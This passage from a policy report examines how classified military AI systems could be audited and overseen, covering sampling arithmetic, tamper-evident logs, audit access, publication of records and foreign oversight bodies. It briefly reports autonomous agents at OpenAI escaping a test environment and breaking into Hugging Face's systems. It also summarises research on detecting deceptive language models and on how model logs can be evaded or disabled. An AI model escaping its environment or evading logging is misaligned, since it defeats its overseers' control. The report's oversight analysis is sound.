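She also warns that formal accountability can fail to supply this evidence. She observes that public trust in the people under scrutiny generally fell over 20 or 30 years of stricter reporting and auditing. Other things changed in those decades, so accountability may not have caused the decline. She plausibly explains part of it by noting that many of these systems produce information the public cannot use. Hospitals, for example, have patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, and the signature protects the hospital more than it informs the patient. If the Pentagon released 900 pages of test results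 for a targeting model, most readers could not use them either.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, raises a related doubt about audits in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999). He argues that governments demand more assurance from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits distort the organisations they examine. The political scientist Bogdanor (*In checking, we trust*) summarises Power's conclusion as a prediction that more auditing is unlikely to bring more transparency or more democracy. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024), Power models how an audit trail shapes the organisation that keeps it.

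This could happen with military AI. If auditors measure how long each target file stays open on an officer's screen, officers can open the file and leave their desks. The log would show two minutes of review for every target, and the auditors would find no problem.

In the earlier example, if the public believed that an audit caught 70 percent of breaches when it really caught 20 percent, a clean result would justify 83 percent confidence, but people would feel 93 percent confident. They might then stop asking questions that they would have kept asking after a self-report. Power's argument is therefore a reason to find out how often an audit misses a breach, but it does not make a self-report more informative.

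### When unchecked trust is more reasonable

Trusting a limit that outsiders cannot check is most reasonable when breaking it would harm the military itself and would be hard to hide. Limits on military AI differ widely in both respects.

| Limit | The military's own reason to keep it | What outsiders would see after a breach | Is unchecked trust reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons must not fire on friendly troops | Very strong | Dead soldiers, whose families ask questions | Mostly |
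| An officer must properly review each AI-generated target | Mixed, because review prevents errors but slows strikes | The damage, but not how long the review took | For a short time |
| No intentional surveillance of Americans | Weak when an agency wants the data | Usually nothing | Hardly |

A good record supports trust in a limit if the record includes failures that the military reported before anyone else found them. A long run of clean reports from an office that has never admitted a mistake is not a good reason for trust. Trust is also safer when the exact wording of the limit is public and officials have to announce any change to it.

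How much confidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. After the clean self-report in the example, there was still an 18 percent chance of a breach. An auditor who caught 70 percent of breaches would find one about 13 percent of the time. If finding a breach lets someone stop the harm, the audit is worthwhile if that harm is more than about eight times as great as the audit's downsides, including the risk that the auditor leaks something. An audit would be easy to justify on this basis for software that helps choose whom to kill, but hard to justify for software that schedules truck repairs.

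Trust can also have a time limit. During a battle it may be unsafe to let an examiner in, and a commander can fairly ask for a few weeks of unchecked trust. The British philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought most secrets would eventually become harmless to publish, but he made an exception for defence and foreign relations, where he saw no natural end to the need for secrecy. Sagar adds that officials can destroy the evidence before it comes out, as some did during the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran. A request to wait is therefore much more reasonable if somebody outside the unit already holds a copy of the logs and a date is set for opening them.

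## What would an audit of a classified AI system require?

An audit is a structured examination of records and systems against a stated standard, and it ends in a written opinion. An auditor of military AI must deal with a model that changes between versions and users whose reasons may be recorded in a different file from their prompts. The simplest limit to consider is a rule that an officer must review each AI-generated target before a strike.

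### A standard precise enough to fail

Two competent auditors could read the same strike file and disagree about whether it shows "appropriate levels of human judgment". They need the limit worded specifically enough that a file can clearly show when it was broken. The stricter versions in this table are illustrations, and no military has adopted them.

| Limit as announced | A version that a record could fail |
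|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Before the strike order, a named officer opened at least one source that did not come from the model, and recorded a decision |
| No intentional surveillance of US persons | Every query about a US person carries the number of an authorisation that was valid that day and covered that person |
| Rigorous testing before deployment | The version in service is the one named in the test report, and it met pass marks set before the test |

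A precise standard can still be a poor one. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. An auditor could check compliance from timestamps alone. But an officer could comply by waiting five seconds without reading anything, and ARI calls the delay a precondition for meaningful oversight, not a guarantee of it.

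Auditors could start from the AI accountability framework that the GAO published in 2021, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring and gives questions and audit procedures for each. They could use it to check whether a command monitors a targeting model for errors after deployment. The framework does not define how much human review a target needs, so whoever sets the limit has to specify how much is enough before the auditor opens any files.

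### Choosing and paying the auditor

AI companies are now having this argument about their own civilian products. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which leading developers committed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

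Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and have sought significant control over what the reviewers publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival.

An investigation at OpenAI shows how narrow an outside examination can be. After the company's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

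A company would have less hold over its auditor if the whole industry shared one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is funded by fees from the American brokers it supervises, so no single broker can dismiss it, though it still depends on the industry. Testing models before release also wouldn't show what a military does with them afterwards.

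*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for auditing AI developers. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the more demanding audits.

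A body outside the Pentagon should select the auditors of a military AI system, and Congress should fund them separately from the programmes they examine. Security clearances are harder to make independent of the Pentagon. If it vets each auditor after learning what the audit is about, it can delay the work for months. A standing pool of auditors who already have clearances would avoid most of that delay. To limit how much any one person learns, the team could divide the work, with one auditor reading the prompts from a secret programme and another examining the model.

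### What tests, logs and people can show

An auditor who has only one kind of evidence can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | What the model can do and what it refuses | What anyone later asked it to do |
| Usage logs | Who asked what, when, and what the model answered | Why they asked, and what they did with the answer |
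| Mission records | Which operation a request served and what followed | Whether people did what the file describes |
| Interviews with users | What users thought they were doing, and which shortcuts are normal | Whether they remember accurately and are being candid |

Suppose an analyst asks a model to list everyone who has called a certain phone number. Tests show that the model can do this, and the log shows that it did. The mission record lists the purpose as tracking a foreign arms dealer. The auditor learns only in an interview that the analyst knew the phone belonged to a student in Ohio. The tests, log and mission record were all accurate, but together they made the search look proper.

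Researchers have argued for years about how much access an auditor needs to the model itself. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that query-only access is not enough. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers has to find failures largely by trial and error. With the model's weights, the auditor can search for inputs that cause a failure, trace how the failure arises, and retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see documents such as the developer's internal test results.

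Goyal and colleagues have since measured what each kind of access adds, and found that it depends on the audit task. They trained detectors for three tasks, varying how much of the model each detector could see, how many queries it had and the detector's size. More queries and a larger detector helped most in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, and seeing inside the model added little.

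Fuller access mattered much more when the audited party might cheat. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different question. A detector given only the final answers did no better than chance, however many answers it had. When it also had the model's raw scores and internal layers, the detector's average score rose to about 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These were small, simple models, so the figures may not carry over to a system like Claude. But a military auditor who types questions into a terminal controlled by the audited unit has the same problem, because the answers may not come from the model in service.

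The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Detectors scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. However, the best-equipped detectors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training data. An auditor should therefore not clear a targeting model just because a lie detector found nothing.

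An audit of the officer-review rule needs little of this, because the rule concerns what people do. The logs and mission records contain the evidence of whether officers looked at the targets. Access to the weights is important when the auditor has to confirm that the model in service is the one that passed its tests, or that nobody has trained away its refusals.

### A log that reveals changes

An auditor needs to know whether anyone has edited the logs. Tamper-evident logging uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different hash, and it is impractical to work backwards from the hash to the text.

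Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later deletes or rewrites entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it. They could replace the hash in entry 501, but then the hash stored in entry 502 would not match, and so on to the end of the log.

A person with full control of the system could recalculate the entire chain. To make this detectable, the system sends its latest hash to the auditor at fixed intervals, such as every hour. The hash reveals nothing about targets or informants, but the auditor can compare it with the log a year later and see whether earlier entries were changed after it was sent. Someone could still rewrite entries added since the last hash was sent, or destroy the whole log, though the auditor would notice that it was gone.

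This method protects an entry only once it is in the log. It will preserve a false reason if an analyst types one for a search, and there may be no entries to protect if someone switches the logging off. Proving that a computer was running the right logging software all along is a harder technical problem.

### How many records must an auditor read?

An auditor cannot read a million requests a day but can draw a definite conclusion from a random sample. If 1 record in 1,000 shows a breach, a randomly drawn record has a 0.999 chance of being clean, and the chance that *n* records are all clean is 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent at 2,995 records, so an auditor who draws that many has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one breach.

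Meeting a breach is different from recognising it. The last column assumes that the auditor recognises 70 percent of the breaches in the sample.

| Share of records that show a breach | Records needed to meet one | Records needed to recognise one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 427 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 428,000 |

The number of files an auditor needs to read hardly depends on the total, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. If each of the first 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign had a file, four auditors could read a random sample of 299 in about a week, at half an hour per file. If every file in the sample showed a proper review, they could say with 95 percent confidence that officers had skipped the review for fewer than 1 in 100 targets. Almost 130 targets could still have gone unreviewed.

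When breaches are rare, an auditor can find one by reading far fewer records if they sample from the requests a classifier has flagged. In the invented classifier example, only 1 request in 100,000 was forbidden, but 9 of every 1,009 flagged requests were. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a forbidden request, an auditor would need to draw about 300,000 from all requests, but only 335 from a month of flagged ones. The auditor should still read some of the requests that the classifier passed, since it may consistently miss a certain kind of misuse.

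Breaches may also be concentrated in one small unit. If that unit produced 500 of the million records, a sample of 2,995 would contain one or two of them, so the auditor should sample small or sensitive units separately.

The arithmetic holds only if the auditor draws the sample. If the unit chooses which 299 files to hand over, it can choose 299 good ones. The unit should commit to a complete numbered list of its records before the auditor generates the random numbers that select the files.

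### Uses that left no record

Even a perfect sample of the log cannot reveal a use that was never logged. An auditor could read 2,995 records and find no breach while another team ran a copy of the model with logging switched off. The FBI's uncounted searches show that this concern is real.

Warehouse auditors check in both directions. They pick items from the stock list and look for them on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list. Similarly, an AI auditor can start with strikes in the mission records and check whether the log contains the requests that led to them. Processing records can also reveal gaps in the log. If the computers processed 20 billion tokens on a day when the log accounts for only 15 billion, someone has to explain the other 5 billion.

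Some records will be missing for innocent reasons, such as the loss of a drone. The auditor should report those uses as unexamined and not count them as clean. If the unit refuses to produce a record without a good justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

Deeper audits can detect more concealment. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks on tests and takes most of the company's statements on trust. A second-level audit takes months and can reveal gaps between policy and practice, but the auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The third level adds continuous monitoring and would catch most concealment. Only the fourth, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, is meant to withstand a determined and well-funded cheat. In January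 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both achievable by late 2027.

These levels describe audits of AI companies. Those companies may not have the military's prompts, so a military would need its own version of them. For the officer-review rule, the second level would already be a large improvement over a self-report.

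### Securing audit rights before the purchase

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier just before signing the contract. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that this is the time to turn general principles into testable terms. The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for a failure. They warn that "demanding assurances is not the same as independently verifying them", and advise states to build their own testing expertise or use trusted outside evaluators.

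The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capability quickly. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials then found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for the weekly deliveries they needed, and put more specific requirements into later contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had similar trouble with software that helps communities plan for disasters. To save time, it bought the software through an existing contract that did not allow it to require any testing by the supplier after the award.

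Speed may create the same problem for newer models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four leading AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each, of a type generally exempt from federal purchasing rules. Such agreements attract companies that do not usually work for the government, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. The Pentagon was also not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, so a team that wrote a good testing clause had no regular way to share it. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation to start collecting these lessons.

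ARI would require suppliers to provide a certificate and a "model card" for each system before they win a contract. The card would describe the system's training data, its known failures, the conditions in which it is likely to do badly and the uses for which it is not certified. ARI gives the example of Maven's image recognition, which was trained mostly on pictures from Afghanistan and the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until it was trained on new images.

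A certificate describes the model as sold, so it cannot show how anyone uses the model later. But the card would give a later auditor a clear standard. If the card rules out use in cities and a mission record shows the system was used in one, the auditor can identify a breach without interpreting the word "appropriate".

A purchase contract can easily require the supplier to open its model and test results to government auditors. Getting access to the military's records is harder. A supplier could ask for a clause requiring the Pentagon to keep its logs for five years and show them to a cleared examiner. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy does not obviously rule this out, because an audit clause does not forbid any use of the model. The Pentagon might still refuse, and then only Congress could impose the audit.

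Cost is a weak reason to refuse an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their second level costs $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.5 percent of a $200 million agreement, although an audit on a classified network would probably cost more.

### What the Pentagon's financial audits show about follow-up

The Pentagon already lets outsiders audit classified spending. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites and whose existence was secret until 1992, received a clean opinion on its accounts for fiscal 2009. Cleared accountants had examined its finances without exposing its satellites. Money is easier to audit than the purpose of a search, but the example shows that secrecy does not make an external audit impossible.

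The audits also have some of the independence that an AI audit would need. The Pentagon's inspector general oversees them and hires private accounting firms for much of the work. The offices under audit therefore do not choose their own auditors, although the defence budget still pays for the audits.

A financial auditor can give a clean opinion, a qualified one with stated exceptions, or an adverse one. If the evidence is too poor to support any conclusion, the auditor issues a disclaimer. An auditor of a military AI system could use the same categories. In a qualified opinion, the auditor might report that officers had reviewed every target in the sample, except in one unit that had kept no logs. From a disclaimer, Congress would learn that the military could not show whether it had obeyed the limit, which is useful to know even if nobody broke it.

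The Pentagon as a whole has never received an audit result better than a disclaimer. About 1,200 auditors took part in its first full audit, for fiscal 2018. "We failed the audit, but we never expected to pass it," said Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary. The fiscal 2025 result, published in December 2025, was the eighth disclaimer in a row.

The effort has still been useful. While preparing for the audits, the Navy found a warehouse in Jacksonville, Florida, with about $126 million of aircraft parts that were missing from its inventory system. The Marine Corps became the first military service to pass, with a clean opinion for fiscal 2023. Auditors also return each year to check whether managers have fixed earlier problems, so managers cannot quietly drop a weakness from the record.

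But the department has faced little penalty for its eight failed audits. Its annual budget grew from under $700 billion to about $850 billion over those years. A bipartisan Senate bill from 2023 would have made any part of the Pentagon that failed its audit return 1 percent of its budget, but it did not become law. Congress did require the Pentagon to obtain a clean audit opinion by the end of 2028.

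Congress has been reluctant to cut the whole defence budget over bad bookkeeping, perhaps because that would punish soldiers who had nothing to do with it. An AI audit could have a narrower consequence. Permission to use a model for a particular task could expire after a year unless the auditor had given a clean opinion or confirmed that the unit had fixed the faults. A command that kept no logs would lose the use of the model until it started keeping them.

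## What could be published without helping an enemy?

An auditor with a clearance can report to Congress in secret, but the public then learns only that an audit took place. Publishing more is harder because enemies can read it too. Still, much of what the Pentagon withholds about its AI would be of little use to them.

### What secrecy protects and what else it covers

Four kinds of information about a military AI system clearly need protection. A published list of targets lets the people on it escape, and details of a source can get an informant killed. An enemy who knows a performance threshold, such as the distance from a hospital at which software stops recommending strikes, knows where to hide. An enemy who knows a weakness can use it to fool the system, for example by waiting for snow before moving tanks. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified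 a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions, but only 30 percent of the time in falling snow.

The same secrecy often covers contract terms, internal rules, totals and failures. These mostly concern how the military behaves, and few would help an enemy hide its forces.

The Pentagon accepts that it classifies too much, so a "secret" stamp is weak evidence that publication would do harm. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's August 2026 notice to industry described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to manage classification.

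Governments that promise transparency about military AI often mean openness to their own staff rather than to the public. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own staff understand its systems, from external transparency, which informs outsiders. A US-led declaration that 54 states had endorsed by then asks for internal transparency, in the form of documentation that is "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel".

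Marijan thinks outside evaluation of these systems is unlikely soon, and warns that disclosing too much detail could help someone poison the systems' data. She proposes that states exchange their policies and some technical information, and notes that some have even disclosed roughly how many nuclear warheads they have. She mainly wants to build trust between states, and a briefing for foreign diplomats would not help voters. But if a government can show its rules to a rival, it can usually publish them for its own citizens too.

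### Six candidates for publication

| Candidate | What the public would learn | What an adversary would learn | Who publishes it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full contract clauses on use | Whether a limit binds, and its exceptions | Which uses the military has given up | OpenAI, in excerpts |
| The policy in force | The rules that staff should follow | General procedures | The Pentagon and the UK Ministry of Defence, in part |
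| Numbers of systems reviewed, approved and waived | Whether anyone uses the review process | Roughly how many such weapons are coming | Nobody regularly |
| Test summaries | Whether a system met pass marks set in advance | That a weakness exists, if it failed | The Pentagon's test office, for some major weapons |
| Incident counts | Whether failures are becoming more common | Roughly how reliable the system is | Nobody, for military AI |
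| Civilian-harm findings | Who died, why, and whether software contributed | Which mistakes the military has made | The Pentagon, for some incidents |

Contract clauses are probably the easiest to publish. OpenAI released its excerpts within days of its agreement, and the Pentagon still included the company in its announcement of classified suppliers two months later. Public contract databases are no substitute for publishing the clauses. Toh and Ayoub found that they give few details of a contract's purpose or progress and omit classified contracts. The Pentagon also removed some entries between 2024 and 2025, including contracts for drone and satellite surveillance.

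Publishing a policy lets outsiders notice and dispute changes to it. Both the 2012 and 2023 texts of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 are public. The 2012 text defined an "unintended engagement" as force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" that were not the intended target. The 2023 text refers instead to force "against" such persons or objects. A bystander killed by a strike on the right target would count under the first definition, but perhaps not under the second. The Pentagon said the change clarified the definition and did not narrow it, but human rights experts feared that it would let the military overlook such deaths. However, the directive does not show how many weapons have gone through its reviews.

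In 2023, the Pentagon declined to say whether any weapon had undergone senior review, explaining that it could not comment on "individual weapons systems". Publishing the total number of weapons reviewed would not identify any system, but an enemy could infer from a rise from zero to one that a new autonomous weapon is coming. The Pentagon could instead publish a range, as American law already allows companies to do with the number of secret surveillance orders they receive. It would not need to collect new data, because it already reports waivers to Congress in confidence.

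A test summary could state who ran the tests, whether the system met its pass marks and whether the version in service is the one tested. It could leave out results for particular conditions, such as snow. Incident counts need a denominator, because 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations are far worse than 20 in a million. The US Air Force already reports serious aircraft accidents per 100,000 flying hours.

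An enemy learns less from published findings on civilian harm than it might seem, because people on the ground already know what a missile hit. The Pentagon has published annual reports on civilian casualties under a 2017 law. But to know whether software recommended a target, readers need the findings on the cause, which the Pentagon has withheld for the Minab school strike. If the cause was an outdated map, the military can correct the map before publishing the findings.

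### What governments already publish about secret work

Since 2014, the year after Edward Snowden's leaks, American intelligence agencies have published surveillance totals that don't reveal whether any particular person is a target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. It also reports that the surveillance court approved two applications under Section 702 and refused one.

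The explanations are as useful as the numbers. When an American's name appears in an intelligence report, the National Security Agency usually hides it, but other agencies can ask to see it. The number of identities it revealed in this way almost doubled in 2025, from 12,873 to 24,487. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, readers might have suspected political spying. ODNI cannot always give a reason, because some reasons would reveal sensitive information. The totals do not show whether any particular search was proper.

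In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and requires teams to assess the ethical risks of their projects. A British voter can read what a project team should have done but can't find out whether the team did it, because the directive doesn't list the projects or publish the assessments.

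American civilian agencies publicly list their AI projects. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to report every AI use by 22 December 2025, including planned, trial and retired ones. The resulting public inventory lists about 3,600 uses. The Department of Health and Human Services alone reported 447 active ones, according to Government Executive (2026).

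The guidance exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies can leave out their national security uses. President Biden's 2024 memorandum required national security agencies to keep an inventory of high-impact uses, but did not require them to publish it or give it to Congress. The White House memorandum that replaced Biden's in June 2026 calls for a new policy on AI in national security systems that matches the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". Officials could use that phrase either to extend the inventory to the military or to exempt the military from it.

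### A one-page record for an invented system

Toh and Ayoub propose that agencies release unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI systems, with links to procurement records and an account of how they managed the risks. The table shows what such a summary might contain for Heron, an invented system that recommends military vehicles as targets.

| Field | Entry for the year | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
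| Purpose | Recommends military vehicles as targets for an officer to approve or reject | Public |
| Supplier and contract | Supplier's name and every clause on permitted or forbidden use | Public |
| Rule on human review | The officer must check one source that did not come from Heron | Public |
| Legal review | Completed, and repeated after two of five updates | Public |
| Legal opinion | Full text | Cleared overseers only |
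| Test result | Met 11 of 12 pass marks; entered service under a waiver | Public |
| Failed test | Misses half of all vehicles in snow | Cleared overseers only |
| Recommendations | 4,000, of which officers rejected 600 | Public after one year |
| Audit of human review | 9 of 300 sampled files showed no second source | Public after one year |
| Incidents | Officers approved 14 wrong recommendations, and 3 led to strikes | Public after one year |
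| Civilian harm | Two strikes killed five civilians; one relied on an outdated map | Public once the inquiry ends |
| Units, places and operations | Full list | Cleared overseers only |
| Confidence score needed for a recommendation | Exact figure | Cleared overseers only |
| Informants' names and access codes | No entry | Withheld |

The public could see that officers rejected 15 percent of Heron's recommendations and that about 3 percent of the sampled files lacked the required second source. If the rejection rate fell to 1 percent the following year, either Heron had improved or officers had stopped checking its recommendations. The audit would help show which, since officers who had stopped checking would probably leave more files without a second source.

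An enemy would learn that Heron exists, that officers use it often and that it failed one test. The list of test conditions would have to stay secret too, because an enemy who had it could try all 12. Overseers can check a file without informants' names, since a code name is enough to show that a second source existed. An examiner investigating a particular strike could ask for the name separately.

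If Heron's existence were secret, the Pentagon could not publish even the first line. It could still publish the number of systems whose records it was withholding, and overseers with security clearances could check that number.

### Fragments, definitions and figures that nobody checks

An enemy can combine facts that are harmless on their own to learn something sensitive. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described this "aggregate" effect of declassification to Lawrence, though he also thinks most misclassified information is not very sensitive. If the Pentagon published Heron's recommendations every month, an enemy could compare them with news reports of strikes and work out which unit used Heron. Annual totals, released a year late, would make this much harder. But delay does not protect information about a lasting weakness. If Heron still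 misses vehicles in snow two years after a test, the old result is as useful to an enemy as a new one.

Officials can also use the argument about fragments to justify withholding anything, because any fact might be the one an enemy is missing. Officials who rely on it should have to tell a cleared reviewer which other facts an enemy would need and what the enemy could then infer.

A second objection is that officials choose what to count. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* traces the FBI's reported searches for Americans' communications from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024. Part of the fall came from the FBI's switch to counting distinct search terms, so an agent who searches for one email address 500 times now adds one to the total. ODNI writes that its counting method "does not change", but the same document later describes the FBI's change.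 Some of the rules raise the total. For example, if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

Even a simple count can be misleading. Government Executive reported that the civilian AI inventory grew 105 percent in a year, while FedScoop put the increase at nearly 70 percent, evidently because the two outlets started from different totals for 2024. Agencies could prevent much of this confusion by publishing their definitions with worked examples, as ODNI does, and by reporting both the old and new counts whenever a definition changes.

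Delaying publication does not fix definitions that make an agency look good, but an audit can check whether staff applied them correctly. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reports that department lawyers checked about 11,000 searches that the FBI had labelled as not concerning Americans and found 66 that did. The lawyers also reviewed 9,089 searches labelled as concerning Americans and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a similar rate of 98.9 percent.

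Both rates leave out the uncounted searches that FBI staff made with the filtering tool. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly found that the FBI was using a second, similar tool without tracking the searches, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

Published figures are also still self-reported. Publication alone helps a little, because insiders can contradict a false figure and reporters can check it against evidence on the ground, as two journalists did with the official rate of civilian deaths from air strikes in Iraq. An audit helps more if the auditors examine the records themselves, which the inspector general did not do for individual FBI searches.

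Officials may also fail to publish at all. The law gives the government 180 days to release surveillance court opinions that contain significant legal interpretations. The deadline for the March opinion, in which the judge found serious problems with the filtering tools, was 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government had not released it almost two weeks later. EPIC, which is suing for the opinion, describes the court's order as the only legal document allowing the programme to continue while Congress tries to reinstate it in statute. Congress could attach a penalty to such deadlines, as it did when it withheld part of Hegseth's travel budget over the boat-strike videos.

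## What powers does an independent oversight body need?

Several democracies have small permanent bodies that examine secret surveillance. Their members hold security clearances but take no orders from the agencies they examine. Suppose a country creates a similar body for military AI, and the body suspects that officers at one command are approving AI-generated targets without checking a second source. The ways its inquiry could fail show which powers it needs.

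### How an inquiry could fail

An oversight body needs access on demand to people and computer systems as well as files. Without it, the command could refuse to show its records, or choose which ones to show. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians, had a similar problem when it investigated the mistreatment of detainees after 2001. The government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from, so in 2018 the committee ended the inquiry early and published what it had.

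The body needs the right to start inquiries itself, without first explaining its suspicions to the command involved. If it could act only at the defense secretary's request, suspicions about a politically awkward command might never be investigated.

An oversight body needs its own engineers so that its investigators can understand what they are given. Engineers can tell whether a log is complete and whether the model in use is the one that passed its tests. The NSA conceded in the phone-records case that no single person had fully understood its system, so a lawyer with a security clearance would have had little chance of understanding it alone.

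An executive that dislikes an oversight body's findings can remove its people or its funding. Members need fixed terms, and nobody they examine should be able to dismiss them. Their budget should also come from outside the organisations they examine. In 2025, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee warned that it might have to stop work for lack of funds. Its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees.

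An oversight body also needs the right to publish its own conclusions, with only real secrets removed. Otherwise, the government can withhold its reports or rewrite them. According to Lawfare, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) began under White House control, and the president could remove its members at will. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report, and one member resigned.

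The command may carry on as before even after the body publishes its findings. So the body needs the power to stop the practice, or to refer it to a prosecutor, court or legislature that has to respond. Letting it stop individual strikes would be dangerous, because an examiner cannot know everything a commander knows. It would be safer to let the body suspend the command's permission to use the model until officers start checking their sources.

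### Five countries compared

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examines secret activities across the federal government. The Netherlands divides the work between the TIB, which must approve the most intrusive surveillance in advance, and the CTIVD, which reviews what the services do. The table compares these bodies with PCLOB, the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner and New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security.

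| Power | US: PCLOB | UK: Commissioner | Canada: NSIRA | Netherlands: TIB and CTIVD | New Zealand: Inspector-General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access on demand | Agency records relevant to its mandate | Whatever information and help he requires | Everything except cabinet secrets | CTIVD can search the services' systems | All security records of two agencies |
| Own inquiries | Yes, with three members | Yes | Yes | CTIVD yes; TIB rules on requests | Yes |
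| Technical staff | Yes | Yes, plus an expert panel | Yes | Yes | Small office |
| Secure tenure | No, unless the courts restore it | Dismissal normally needs a vote of both Houses | Dismissal only for cause | Six-year terms; dismissal only on legal grounds | Dismissal needs a vote in Parliament |
| Right to publish | Yes, without secrets | Through the prime minister, who can remove passages | Yes, without secrets | CTIVD yes, without secrets | Yes, without secrets |
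| Stop or refer | Advice only | Judges can refuse most warrants | Reports possible illegality to the minister, who must tell the attorney general | TIB can refuse requests; CTIVD can halt some cyber operations | Recommendations |
| Armed forces | Counterterrorism only | Surveillance and treatment of detainees | National security and intelligence activities | Military intelligence service only | No |

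The British and Dutch bodies have the strongest powers to stop an activity, but those powers apply to surveillance. No body in the table has general authority over how armed forces choose targets. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes PCLOB's task as analysing the executive branch's counterterrorism actions. A drone strike on a suspected terrorist might fall within that task, but the air campaign against Iran would mostly fall outside it. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2020* (2022) has a chapter on the Ministry of Defence, but the commissioner does not review air strikes. NSIRA has the widest reach because it can examine the intelligence work of both the Canadian military and the civilian agencies.

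These boundaries leave gaps when soldiers do work that resembles a spy agency's. In 2020 the newspaper NRC revealed that a Dutch army unit had been collecting online information about Dutch society during the pandemic. The unit was not part of the military intelligence service, so it fell outside the normal remit of the TIB and the CTIVD. New Zealand moved towards closing a similar gap in 2023, when it passed a law to create a separate Inspector-General of Defence. The law followed an inquiry that found the country's defence force had given the public wrong information about civilian casualties in a 2010 raid in Afghanistan.

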